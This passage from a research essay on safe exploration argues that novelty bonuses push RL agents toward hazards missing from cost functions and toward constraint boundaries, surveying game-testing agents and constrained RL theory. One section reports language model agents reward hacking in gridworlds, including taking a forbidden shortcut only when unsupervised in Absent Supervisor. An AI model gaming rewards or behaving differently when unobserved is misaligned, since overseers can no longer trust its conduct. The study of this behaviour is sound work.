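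The natural objection is that designers can foresee hazards in places that neither they nor the agent have visited. They can write a penalty for entering a furnace without first driving a robot into one. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) uses five kinds of cost: for hitting or entering hazards, exceeding a speed limit, rising above a set height, touching the ground with a restricted limb, and leaving a permitted region. A speed limit applies in every room, visited or not. A boundary covers everything outside it, including the lift shaft if the designers left that out of the permitted region.

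Reddy and colleagues let people judge imagined behaviour. They train a model of how the environment responds to actions and use it to generate four kinds of imaginary run: those on which several reward models disagree, those with high predicted reward, those with low predicted reward, and those unlike any the user has labelled. The last kind explores novel behaviour without the danger of carrying it out. Trained on labels for these runs, the reward model classified every unsafe state in the square correctly, and the agent never entered the trap. The method of Zhang and colleagues, which generates violations from safe demonstrations, also covers some places that nobody has visited.

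Both methods show that a cost function can be accurate in places the agent has never actually visited, so the premise should count imagined visits as well as real ones. This still leaves out hazards that nobody imagined. The experiment with the square made imagining easy because the simulated user had access to the true reward and the method could ask about any position, whether or not the agent could reach it from its starting point. The researchers designed the task so that realistic runs alone should not succeed. In a car-racing game, by contrast, realistic runs worked best, and Reddy and colleagues note that people can find unrealistic ones hard to interpret and label. Keeping runs realistic also keeps them close to the data used to train the method's model.

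Rules have a similar limit, since each covers only the kind of harm it was written for. A robot can obey the speed limit and stay inside its permitted region, yet still drive into a lift shaft there. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that simulating the listed costs also cannot identify hazards that the designers omitted.

### The bonus and the gap rise together

The first two premises do not imply that the bonus is high where the gap in the cost function is large, because the agent's history is separate from the designers'. At the start of training, the agent has not been anywhere, so it earns the same bonus in an aisle that the designers have measured to the centimetre as it does at the open shaft.

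One reason to expect unfamiliar places to contain hazards the cost function misses is that designers, data collectors and randomly exploring agents all rarely visit places that are remote, hard to enter or dangerous. In the square that Reddy and colleagues used, the trap was far from the starting corner, so it was both unfamiliar to the agent and absent from its reward model. Their experiment supports this overlap but does not show that a novelty bonus leads an agent to such places, because it used no bonus and the researchers themselves moved the starting point close to the trap.

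The overlap also tends to grow as the agent explores. Suppose a building has 100 places and the designers checked the 80 closest to the robot's starting point. At first, 20 per cent of the unvisited places are unchecked. Once the robot has covered 60 of the checked places, the share is 50 per cent. Once it has covered all 80, only unchecked places still earn the full bonus. If the designers had checked 80 places at random, the share would stay near 20 per cent.

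The overlap does not have to be close. Let v(s) be the number of visits to place s. Then

average gap per visit = average gap over all places + Cov(v, g) / average of v,

where the covariance, Cov(v, g), is positive if the agent tends to make more visits to places with larger gaps. In the four-zone example, suppose that entering C does 1 unit of harm and that the charge in B is accurate. The gap is then 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 0.25. The random robot visits every zone equally, so its covariance is zero and its average gap per visit is also 0.25. For the robot with the bonus, the covariance is 0.75 and the average number of visits is 3, which raises the average gap per visit to 0.5.

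Part of that increase comes from the penalty, which keeps the robot out of B, where the gap is zero, so more of its visits go to C and D. Even if the designers' knowledge were unrelated to the agent's, an agent that avoids listed hazards would still make all its harmful visits in places where the specified cost is too low to stop it.

### Errors in the cost function tend to be low

Omitting a hazard can only make the specified cost too low, but learned costs can err in either direction. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, explain how they can be too high. Some methods estimate the probability that each step of a run is safe, based on its resemblance to what experts did, and then multiply these probabilities. Suppose 19 steps each get 0.99 and one unusual step gets 0.05. The product is about 0.04,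 which gives the whole run about a 96 per cent chance of breaking a constraint. An agent trained on such estimates may avoid everything the experts did not demonstrate.

If a cost function overestimates the cost of every unfamiliar place, the premise is false and the argument fails. In the four-zone example, a small overestimate is enough. With a weight of 5 on cost, a false cost above 0.12 in C and D brings their scores below 0.4, so the robot never leaves A and never learns that D is harmless. Because the bonus then produces no exploration, the designers may be tempted to lower the weight or raise the bonus until the robot moves.

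Papadopoulos and Vouros also describe the opposite failure, in which the agent may take an unsafe step when the estimated probability of safety is near 0.5 and the reward is high. A novelty bonus adds reward to such steps, since steps that experts never demonstrated are often new to the agent too. Papadopoulos and Vouros propose limiting the value of an undemonstrated action to that of the closest demonstrated one. They prove that this limit holds when the agent classifies each state as safe or unsafe, but it is not guaranteed when the agent has only a probability of safety.

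Errors that balance out on average can still lead an agent into danger, because the agent chooses where to go. Suppose two unfamiliar places each have a true cost of 1, but the cost function assigns 0 to the first and 2 to the second, so its average error is zero. If the agent's score for each place is a novelty bonus of 1 minus 5 times the assigned cost, the places score 1 and −9. The agent then enters only the first place, where the assigned cost is 1 unit too low.

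This selection adds to the bias that Gao and colleagues measured in estimates of future cost. They observe that underestimation generally encourages exploration and overestimation discourages it, so high-cost states with low estimates look safe and attract the agent. The argument therefore requires only that cost is underestimated in some places the agent can reach, as long as overestimates do not keep it from exploring altogether.

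### The agent gets there, and the bonus is large enough

A bonus that fades may not matter for long. Caron and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that a bonus based on information gain shrinks to zero as the agent learns how its environment works. The values the agent assigns to states then approach those it would have assigned without the bonus. In the four-zone example, the robot eventually returns to A because the bonus for visiting C has faded.

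However, the bonus fades only because the agent keeps visiting. If the best familiar place earns Δ more task reward than the hazard, the hazard stops being attractive for good once β/√n falls below Δ, or when n exceeds (β/Δ)². The earlier count of six visits to C assumed that A's score stays at 0.4. If A's bonus also fades, the robot returns to C from time to time and makes 11 visits in all, given β = 1 and Δ = 0.3. With Δ = 0.03, it would make more than 1,100. Designers add novelty bonuses mainly when task reward is sparse, which is also when Δ is likely to be small.

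Information gain can fade more slowly than 1/√n, the rate for a count-based bonus after n visits. For one class of models, Caron and colleagues derive a rate that depends on the number of dimensions in the agent's states and actions and on how smoothly the environment responds to them. With two dimensions and low smoothness (α = 1 in their formula), the rate is n^(−1/4), where n is now the total amount of data. A tenfold reduction then takes 10,000 times as much data, whereas a count-based bonus needs 100 times as many visits. They note that an agent that chooses its data well may beat this rate. For prediction errors in a noisy environment, they do not guarantee that the bonus fades at all.

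The bonus fading in one place also does not reduce it in the next. When Hou and colleagues trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, its bonus declined gradually as the rooms it knew became less novel, then spiked at around 20 million steps when it entered a new region. A hazard may also offer task reward that the agent discovers only because the bonus led it there. If C gave a task reward of 0.35, the robot would keep preferring it to A after the bonus was gone. Where one visit is enough to cause harm, the bonus fades only after the harm is done.

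Death may also deter a curious agent. In their large study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues hid the end-of-episode signal from the agents, partly because it can reveal too much about the task. In the game Breakout, for instance, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, an agent would avoid death only if it was boring. The agents learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had already seen many times. A hazard that ends the episode might therefore deter a curious agent even if no cost is specified for it.

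The prospect of losing future bonus deters an agent from fatal hazards more strongly the farther it has to travel after a restart. Suppose each step at the edge of known territory earns a bonus of 0.2 and each step on familiar ground earns 0.02. If the agent needs ten familiar steps to get back to the edge, it loses 1.8 in bonus by dying, so a fatal spot with a one-time bonus of 1 is not worth visiting. If it needs only five, it loses 0.9, and the visit is worthwhile. The deterrent is therefore weakest for hazards near the starting point, however much damage they do.

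Many harms do not end the episode. A robot that knocks over a drum of solvent or injures someone can keep driving and collecting bonuses. An agent can also receive a high novelty bonus when it dies. In one run of Montezuma's Revenge that Burda and colleagues charted, several of the spikes in the bonus came when the character lost a life.

Designers could strengthen the deterrent against dying by excluding novelty rewards that come after a death from the agent's return. But when Burda and colleagues trained agents on novelty alone in the same game, agents whose return included those later rewards found more rooms. A designer who wants agents to explore widely therefore has a reason to weaken the deterrent.

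An agent may also have incentives that compete with curiosity. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compares several such incentives in grid worlds and finds that the best one depends on how random the environment is and whether it contains fatal dangers. The paper suggests that balancing the search for information with a drive for control could lead to safe exploration.

A novelty bonus does not have to lead an agent to violate its safety constraints. *ActSafe* (2024) rewards an agent for reaching states where its model of the environment is uncertain, while keeping it within the constraints. The paper proves that this is safe for a class of systems with continuous states and actions, and a practical version outperformed the baselines on most of its test tasks.

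*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) gives an agent a fallback policy. At every step, the algorithm calculates an upper estimate of the total cost if the fallback took over, under the worst plausible model of the environment. If exploring further would push this estimate over the budget d, the fallback takes control for the rest of the run. With high probability, this keeps the expected total cost below d.

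The proof allows for the agent not knowing how the environment behaves, but it limits only the sum of the specified costs. If the warehouse's cost function assigns zero to the lift shaft, a fall adds nothing to that sum, so the agent can fall down the shaft and still meet the guarantee.

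## What curious agents have been seen to do

The best-known observation of curious agents near danger comes from Burda and colleagues, who tested random network distillation on Atari games in 2018. After the agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept going back to objects that could kill their character. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off bridges that disappear. They behaved similarly in another game, Pitfall!

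Burda and colleagues' tentative explanation is that dangerous states are hard to reach, so they make up little of the agent's past experience and the bonus for them stays high. For example, a character can stand on an empty floor for thousands of steps, but it is directly above a skull only for a moment during a well-timed jump, and it loses a life if it mistimes the jump. If this is right, some states stay unfamiliar because they are dangerous, even when they are close to the starting point.

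The earlier chart of the bonus over one episode fits this explanation. In that episode, the agent passed through 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. Burda and colleagues link eight of the moments marked on the chart to narrow escapes from an enemy, four to lost lives and three to difficult obstacles. But the large spike at the end came from handling the torch, which is not a hazard. The bonus seems to be higher for rare events, whether or not they are dangerous.

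These agents were rewarded only with the game's score and the bonus, with no safety cost, so every hazard was like zone C in the warehouse example. A penalty for lost lives might have kept the agents away from the skull, just as the specified cost keeps the robot out of zone B. The observation supports the premises that the bonus is high in unfamiliar states and that agents reach those states. It does not test what happens when a cost function covers some hazards but not others.

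The design choice described earlier, to keep counting novelty found after a death, may also have encouraged the behaviour. Burda and colleagues watched the agents play but did not count how often this happened or compare them with agents that had no bonus.

The type of bonus also matters. In the same experiments, agents that earned a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation ended up walking back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent at the doorway could never predict which room it would see next. This is the noisy-TV problem, and here it kept the agents in a harmless place. They averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for agents with no bonus and 8,152 for the agents with random network distillation, which were the ones that played with skulls.

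Even these agents explored mainly through short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object or avoid it. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish, an agent must leave two easy doors shut and save two keys for the last two doors. Burda and colleagues found that their agents rarely did this because the bonus was too weak to encourage it. A similar robot would be more likely to drive through an open gate into a lift shaft than to reach a hazard behind several locked doors.

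### Finding mistakes in games

Game companies use curious agents to find what their designers overlooked, such as a missing section of wall. The gap is a little like an unlisted hazard, because the designers meant to keep players out of an area, but nothing in the game does.

Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this at the games company Electronic Arts. They built a map 500 metres square and 50 metres high, with lifts, climbable walls and platforms that a player can reach only by a series of jumps. They trained 320 agents on it at once, with novelty as the only reward. A position counted as new if it was more than 5 metres from every position already visited. The reward for a position was

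0.5 · (1 − N/500),

where N is the number of visits by all the agents together. It starts just below 0.5, halves by the 250th visit and reaches zero at the 500th.

The agents covered 90 per cent of the map in about 24 hours. A random policy, which also restarted from places already visited, reached only the easily accessible areas. The researchers had planted several kinds of bug. The agents left the map through a wall segment with a missing collision box, and they found every planted spot where a player could get stuck.

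The agents also found mistakes that nobody had planted. In one place, they fell into a gap between two platforms and could not get out. In another, they got wedged between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky and off the map. They climbed a badly sloped wall to a platform that designers meant players to reach only by lift. They also got into one of two regions that were supposed to be unreachable.

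This is good evidence that a novelty bonus can take agents to places that designers did not think about, including places that random exploration misses. But these agents had no penalties to avoid and no other task, and they found mistakes because they went almost everywhere. If bugs were scattered evenly over the map, an agent that covered 90 per cent of it would find about 90 per cent of them, even with no tendency to seek them out. The result does not show that curious agents visit overlooked places more often than other unfamiliar places.

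In *Level QA testing with curiosity-driven AI agents*, a master's thesis at Aalto University, an agent searched a level in the game engine Unreal Engine 5 for missing colliders, the invisible shapes that make objects solid. The agent received a bonus based on visit counts. It explored the whole level and was better at finding collision bugs than both a random policy and a human tester. A comparison with one tester on one level is weak evidence about human testers in general.

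Curious agents do not always outperform other methods. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, from 2022, compares curious agents that use random network distillation with Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves the positions it has reached, returns to promising ones and explores from there. This version of Go-Explore explores with random actions and chooses where to restart partly by how rarely agents have visited each position.

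On a small map about 100 metres square, Go-Explore consistently found both planted bugs. One let agents climb the boundary wall and fall off the map, and the other let them enter a solid block. On a map about 1.5 kilometres square, Go-Explore took at most ten hours to cover the area where players were supposed to walk, and it found many positions outside that area. The curious agents and a purely random explorer made little progress on the larger map.

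The researchers then let the curious agents restart from the same promising positions. The agents did better than random exploration at first but fell behind later. One suggested reason is that what they had learned about exploring did not carry over to new regions, perhaps because they preferred areas where they had earned a bonus before.

This seems to conflict with the Electronic Arts result, in which random actions failed even with restarts. But the maps and bonuses were different, and the Go-Explore experiments restarted agents much more often. A map that requires a long series of well-timed jumps also favours an agent that can learn to jump. Go-Explore still shows that an agent can reach overlooked places without a novelty bonus, as long as it explores thoroughly. It relies on restoring saved positions, which is easy in a game but impossible for a robot wrecked in a fall.

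*Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) shows how much curious agents can leave unexplored. The game is a maze of rooms, doors, buttons and fires. The paper compares a single curious agent with a pair in which one agent acted and the other only watched and shared what it saw. It measures entity coverage, the percentage of door and button states that the agents observed or used, averaged over ten runs per level.

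On medium-sized levels, the pair covered more than 70 per cent and the single agent less than 60 per cent. On large levels, coverage reached at most about 55 per cent, even with more time. Both arrangements used curiosity, so the comparison measures the benefit of a second observer. The study did not count bugs. It bears mainly on the premise that the agent can reach the hazard, since these agents often failed to reach or operate ordinary doors.

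### Novelty bonuses for language models

Researchers also use novelty bonuses when training language models to reason. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks its final answers, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. A model trained this way may settle on one style of solution too early, and a bonus for unusual attempts can delay that.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a model with four billion parameters on mathematics problems. They first counted how often the model produced similar reasoning, but their method put most attempts in the same few groups, so the counts were a poor measure of novelty. They then measured how unlikely the model was to write each answer. Their bonus B is the average of −log p over the answer's word-pieces, where p is the probability the model gave each piece. B is about 0.69 if every piece had a probability of 0.5,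 and about 5 if every piece had a probability of 0.0067.

Dai and colleagues warn that unlimited exploration could reward strange answers that are wrong or badly written. They therefore cap the bonus:

total reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, α · B),

where r is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap, and ω is a weight that usually shrinks during training.

For example, suppose a wrong answer has r = −1, with ω = 1, α = 0.3 and κ = 4. An ordinary wrong answer with B = 0.69 gets a bonus of 0.21, for a total of −0.79. Without the cap, a bizarre wrong answer with B = 5 would get a bonus of 1.5 and a total of +0.5, so training could reinforce it. The cap limits its bonus to 0.25 and its total to −0.75.

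The bonus raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6 when its weight stayed high early in training and then dropped abruptly. The average was 48.7 when the weight decreased linearly, and 48.2, the same as without a bonus, when it never decreased. These results support the earlier point that a persistent bonus can interfere with the task. They are not evidence of harm, because a program checks the answers and the model has little opportunity to score well with wrong ones.

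Other researchers take similar precautions. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) limits its bonus because, on hard problems, a model can earn a reward for variety much more easily than one for a correct answer. *ExTra* (2026) gives its bonus only to correct answers, so that the model does not learn to produce "diverse failures". These precautions show that researchers take the risk seriously, but not how often the problem would occur without them.

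They also depend on knowing which answers are correct. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains models on tasks without an answer key, and the main reward comes from comparing pairs of responses. It adds an optional bonus, weighted at 0.1, for responses whose internal representation in the model differs from those of other attempts at the same prompt. A response whose novelty is two standard deviations above average therefore gains 0.2. If the comparison misses a flaw in that response, no separate correctness check withholds the bonus. This is closer to the warehouse robot's situation, where the robot earns a bonus in places where nobody has checked the cost function.

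### Exploits caused by too little exploration

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* provides contrary evidence. In its text version of AI Safety Gridworlds, models settled on behaviour that exploited the reward because they explored too little.

The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. In one environment, Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a square that the designers do not want the agent to use. Crossing it always reduces the hidden reward, but reduces the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. After training, two of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model earned about 25 points of visible reward and 10 of hidden reward. The largest model had reached about 40 points of visible reward and 25 of hidden reward when its training stopped, but it had not fully settled.

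In another environment, Boat Race, the agent earns visible reward for crossing arrow squares in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. The models instead learned to step on and off a single arrow. The two larger models ended with about 22 points of visible reward and almost no hidden reward, although completing laps can earn a hidden reward of about 50.

Before training, all the models scored too badly to show this gap between visible and hidden reward. The paper attributes the later failure to the models' initial competence. They could already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so they found an exploit almost immediately, and training reinforced it before they had tried anything else.

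Several attempted remedies failed:

- A prompt that encouraged the model to consider unexplored areas delayed the exploit in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two made no difference there.
- More precise credit for individual steps did not change the result in the two environments where the researchers tried it.
- A small entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the model's choice of words, left the exploits in place. A bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

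None of these remedies is a novelty bonus, so the experiments leave open whether one would have helped. An entropy bonus makes each word less predictable, which is different from trying a new route and following it to the end.

More exploration might have made little difference, because the safe behaviour earns barely any more visible reward. A much larger model that completed laps in Boat Race without this training earned 24.1 points of visible reward and 48.4 of hidden reward. The trained models were already earning about 22 visible points by exploiting one arrow, so discovering laps would have gained them only about two more. In Absent Supervisor, the short route earns more visible reward whenever the supervisor is away, so an agent that had tried both routes would still have a reason to take the short one. The model with the exploration prompt explored more at first, but settled on the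 short route after finding it.

Exploration is more promising where the visible reward is also the safety score. In Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without entering the water. The smaller models mistook water for the goal. Entering it ended the episode quickly, which lost them fewer points than wandering around, so training reinforced the mistake. One run with the largest model found the real goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum, but other runs did not. A novelty bonus might help an agent escape this kind of mistake, because the safe route already earns more visible reward once the agent finds it.

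### Partial tests with known hazards

No published experiment seems to vary both the novelty bonus and the completeness of the cost function while measuring true cost. Several vary one of the two.

*From Curiosity to Competence* compares agents with different types of curiosity. The agents explored a small grid with solid floor, slippery ice and deadly lava. To leave the starting area, they had to pass through a narrow gap between walls and lava. One agent earned a reward for visiting rarely seen states, another for information gain, and a third for empowerment, its control over what happens next. The researchers ran each agent five times for 10,000 steps and counted deaths and newly discovered states.

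In a grid containing ice and lava, the agent that sought information explored the most but often risked death. It kept trying to learn how the ice behaved, which was random, and slipped into the lava. The agent that sought control stayed at the start and never died. An agent given the sum of the two rewards made more discoveries per death, because it explored most of the grid but avoided places it could not control once it recognised them. The advantage was smaller for an agent that had to learn its own representation of the grid from images.

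In this experiment, the choice of bonus changed how often agents died. But the lava had no specified cost, so the experiment cannot show whether a bonus directs agents towards hazards that a cost function omits. The result also complicates the case for information gain, which can measure learning better than visit counts do and still lead an agent into danger.

In skill discovery, an agent learns a range of behaviours without a task, usually by trying to cover as many states as possible. Work in this area varies what the agent knows about hazards. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024) tested agents in two environments where the left side was hazardous and the right side was safe. An established method with no information about the hazards tried to cover both sides. A new method, trained with videos of desirable movement to the right and undesirable movement to the left, covered the safe side well and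 avoided the hazardous one. The videos covered the only hazard in the test, so the agent had no other hazards to find.

*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to guide exploration. A labeller marks short stretches of behaviour as bad, neutral or good, and the method gives each state a weight based on its distance from the nearest example of each kind. The weight is near 0 for states close to bad examples, near 1 for those close to neutral ones and near 2 for those close to good ones. The method multiplies the reward for exploring by this weight. With few labels, the agents in the paper's experiments learned varied behaviour and avoided the hazards.

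Under this formula, a state equally far from all three kinds of example gets a weight of 1, the same as a neutral state. An agent could therefore get as much reward for exploring an open lift shaft as for exploring an ordinary aisle, until someone labels something like the shaft. The method reduces this problem by collecting labels for behaviour unlike anything already labelled.

Other studies measure the effects of exploration when the cost function is complete. Li, Kooij and Spaan compared agents with and without optimistic exploration, which favours actions that might turn out well and is related to a novelty bonus but not the same. In tasks with a speed limit, optimistic exploration increased the cost during training, though their own version kept it within the budget. In navigation tasks, where costs were rare, it made little difference, and agents exceeded the budget mainly because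 of the underestimated costs described earlier. These results suggest that exploration can raise costs even without blind spots, since the benchmark's cost function included every hazard that counted. Any test of blind spots has to separate their effect from the effect of exploration itself.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) compares agents that know the true cost function with agents that use one inferred from feedback, and measures violations of the true cost. Novelty is used only to choose which behaviour to show the evaluator, and the agent receives no bonus for it. The inferred costs tended to be too high, whereas blind spots arise from costs that are too low.

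### The missing experiment

A direct test would combine these designs. Experimenters could build a simulated warehouse with ten kinds of hazard and give every agent the same delivery task. Some agents would receive no novelty bonus, and others a small or large one. Within each group, the cost function would include all ten kinds of hazard for some agents and eight, five or none for others. Experimenters would then measure the true cost of each run with a complete cost function hidden from the agents.

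The four-zone example shows what the argument predicts. Zones B and C are hazardous, but the incomplete cost function omits C. The table gives the number of harmful visits in 12 moves, followed in brackets by the number that the specified cost records.

| Agent | Complete cost function | Cost function that omits C |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Novelty bonus | 0 (0) | 6 (0) |
| Random choice | 6 (6) | 6 (3) |

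The right-hand column repeats the earlier results. With the complete function, the curious robot avoids C as well as B, so it explores only harmless zone D. The important quantity is how much more harm the bonus adds when the list is incomplete:

(harm with bonus − harm without bonus, incomplete list) − (harm with bonus − harm without bonus, complete list).

In this example, the difference in the harm added by the bonus under the two lists is (6 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 6. If the bonus added the same amount of harm with either list in a real experiment, the difference would be zero. The bonus would still be dangerous, but the harm would come from exploration in general, for example through accidents near listed hazards.

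The cost budget could distort the result. Suppose that early in training each of ten kinds of hazard adds 5 to the cost of an episode, for a total of 50, and the budget is 25. If the cost function omits five of them, the recorded total falls to 25, and the adjustable penalty λ stops rising. The agent then has less reason to avoid even the hazards that are still counted, so true cost could rise without a novelty bonus. Experimenters could prevent this by repeating the runs with the same fixed λ for every agent.

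Researchers should also vary which hazards they leave out of the cost function. They could omit hazards at random in some runs and omit those farthest from the starting point in others. If the novelty bonus did much more harm in the runs with distant omissions, that would support the premise that unfamiliar places and gaps in the cost function tend to coincide. If it did similar harm in both, the main cause would be that listed penalties steer exploration towards whatever the list omits.

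The experiment would also need an agent that explores thoroughly without a novelty bonus, such as Go-Explore, with the same cost function. The fair comparison is between agents that have visited the same number of different places. If Go-Explore then did as much harm as the curious agents, the danger would come from visiting so many places, and removing the bonus would not help designers who wanted the same coverage.

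Much of the software needed already exists. Experimenters could adapt the hidden scores in AI Safety Gridworlds or switch off the costs in Safety Gymnasium one at a time.

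## Why exploration gathers at the edge of what is permitted

The lift shaft is dangerous because the cost function assigns it no cost. A listed hazard can also endanger a curious robot that spends a lot of time right beside it. Suppose the warehouse has a loading dock with a steep drop, and the designers penalise the robot for coming within half a metre of the edge. At 0.6 metres there is no penalty, which is correct. But if the robot's position estimate is off by 20 centimetres, it may be at 0.4 metres, inside the forbidden strip. The same error would not matter in the middle of the floor.

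A constraint boundary is the set of states or policies whose specified cost equals its limit. For states, it might be a line on the floor half a metre from the dock. For policies, it is those whose expected total cost equals the budget d. The gap g is large in a blind spot, and the agent gets no warning. At a constraint boundary, g may be close to zero, but a small error is enough to put the agent over the limit.

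Exploration tends to bring agents to the edge of what is permitted for two reasons. States well within the limits lose their novelty before those at the edge do, and an agent whose best policy would exceed its safety budget ends up using the whole budget.

### Novelty runs out in the middle first

A robot that starts in the middle of a permitted area drives through the middle on its way to everywhere else, and each trip lowers the bonus there. The robot would still earn the full bonus in the forbidden region, but the penalty keeps it out. Over time, the permitted places with the highest bonus are increasingly those along the edge.

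If the bonus depends on visit counts, this effect is temporary, because the edge becomes familiar too. It can last longer if the bonus comes from a model that generalises from nearby places, because a spot at the edge has visited neighbours on only one side, while a spot in the middle of the floor has them on every side.

Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026), in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes*, analyse this effect in Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a function from a few measurements and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. They attribute the extra uncertainty near an edge to the lack of neighbours beyond it. A corner has a quarter of an interior point's neighbourhood in two dimensions, and 1/64 in six. When they generated 10,000 random sets of measurements on a square, the most uncertain point was usually near a corner.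 The measured values did not affect this, because with fixed settings the uncertainty depends only on where the measurements are.

The region in these experiments was the area under study, with no safety constraint or reinforcement-learning agent. Where a penalty closes off a region, points near the edge also have neighbours on only one side, so a similar bias seems likely, but the paper does not test this. The bias also depends on how points are chosen. Selection rules that chose the measurement most informative about the whole region picked points further inside, so a bonus for that kind of information might lead to less crowding at the edge than a bonus for uncertainty alone.

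Even without any such bias, an agent that covers the permitted region evenly will usually be close to breaking some rule when there are many limits, because most of the region lies near its edge. In a square, 36 per cent of the area lies within a tenth of the width from a side. If ten quantities, such as position, speed and load, each have an upper and a lower limit, about 89 per cent of the permitted combinations have at least one quantity within a tenth of its range from a limit.

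### Why the best policy spends the whole budget

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every policy with the highest possible reward would exceed the budget d, then every best policy within the budget uses all of it. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions.

For example, suppose the budget is 25. A cautious policy has a reward of 60 and a cost of 15, while a bold one has a reward of 100 and a cost of 65. If the robot follows the bold policy in one episode out of five and the cautious policy in the rest, its average cost is 0.2 · 65 + 0.8 · 15 = 25. Its average reward is 68, so the cautious policy was not the best one within the budget. Any policy whose cost is below the budget can be improved in the same way, by mixing in a little of a policy that exceeds it. The proof takes a weighted average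 of how often the two policies take each action in each state, and a single policy can reproduce that average.

The penalty weight λ gives another way to see this. The agent maximises

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

and at the best solution

λ(J_C(π) − d) = 0.

This condition, called complementary slackness, means that either λ is zero or the policy's cost equals the budget. If λ were zero, the agent would maximise reward alone and choose the bold policy, whose cost of 65 exceeds the budget. So λ must be positive, and the cost must equal the budget of 25.

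In this example, the right value of λ is 0.8, where the two policies score the same. Without the constant λd, the cautious policy scores 60 − 0.8 · 15 = 48 and the bold one scores 100 − 0.8 · 65 = 48. If λ is slightly lower, the bold policy scores higher and the cost jumps to 65, while a slightly higher λ favors the cautious policy and the cost drops to 15. This is one reason algorithms that adjust λ may swing back and forth around the budget instead of settling on it.

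A novelty bonus can push the agent to the cost limit even when the task alone would not. Suppose the budget is 25 and the best policy for delivering packages costs only 10, so the budget has no effect. With a bonus, the best policy without a budget might tour the whole building at a cost of 40. The theorem then applies, and the best policy within the budget costs exactly 25, up from 10. The theorem assumes a fixed reward, but a novelty bonus shrinks, so this pressure lasts only while the bonus is large enough that the best policy without a budget would cost more than 25.

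Trained agents do not always find the best policy. In a simulated navigation task, Fan and colleagues found that two existing methods settled on policies well under the cost budget. Their method, which raises the cost when the policy is under budget and lowers it when the policy is over, stayed closest to the budget and earned the most reward, though they tested it only on this task. They treat a smaller gap between a policy's cost and the budget as better performance. That is reasonable if the cost is accurate, but if the cost is too low, the unused budget keeps the agent safe.

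### How an underestimate breaks the budget

Suppose a policy has an estimated cost of 25, exactly the budget, but the estimate is 20 per cent too low, as can happen when an agent picks the smallest of several noisy estimates. The actual cost is then 25 / 0.8 = 31.25, which exceeds the budget by a quarter.

The next table compares it with a policy that has an estimated cost of 15.

| Estimates too low by | Actual cost if the estimate is 25 | Actual cost if the estimate is 15 |
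|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 15 |
| 10% | 27.8 | 16.7 |
| 20% | 31.25 | 18.75 |
| 40% | 41.7 | 25 |

Any underestimate puts the first policy over budget. The second stays within it until the estimates are more than 40 per cent too low.

If the cost function is correct and only the forecast is low, the agent can discover the mistake. An algorithm that adjusts λ using the costs of finished episodes would record about 31.25 and raise the penalty. But if the cost function is 20 per cent too low everywhere, the recorded cost is also 25, and nothing prompts a correction.

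A uniform error of this kind does no harm if the threshold is too low by the same proportion, because the boundary of what is permitted stays in the right place. Li and colleagues treat the cost function and the threshold as two parts of one constraint, and require the learned constraint to be functionally equivalent to the true one. For example, a learned cost of 20 against a threshold of 20 admits the same policies as a true cost of 25 against a threshold of 25.

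Designers can also leave a margin. If they expect estimates to be 20 per cent low, they can set the budget to 20, so that a policy with an estimated cost of 20 actually costs 25. Exploration will then gather at the new limit, as it may after any rule that moves the boundary. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) uses a margin that starts large and shrinks as the agent collects data, and proves that in settings without a known safe policy, the total violation stays bounded however many episodes the agent runs. The shrinking margin suits errors that more data will reduce, but more cost data will not reveal an unlisted hazard.

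### What explorers with a cost limit did

Researchers have tested agents that explore as widely as a cost limit allows by maximising entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread their visits. With four zones, entropy is about 1.39 if the agent splits its time equally, and about 0.17 if it spends 97 per cent of its time in one zone and 1 per cent in each of the others. A novelty bonus affects the agent mainly during training, but an entropy objective still rewards wide coverage at the end of training.

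The argument for using the whole budget also applies here. A mixture of two patterns of visits has at least the average of their entropies, so an agent with unused budget could explore more by mixing in some of a higher-entropy policy that exceeds the budget.

Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, compared four methods in five simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. Each unsafe interaction cost 1. An agent that maximised entropy without a constraint explored widely but exceeded the cost limit. Maps of its visits in three simpler tasks showed that it covered both dangerous and safe areas. Two constrained agents with a different exploration objective stayed within the limit but explored poorly in three of the five tasks. Yang and Spaan's method, which maximises entropy and adjusts a penalty weight on cost, explored well and ended within the limit.

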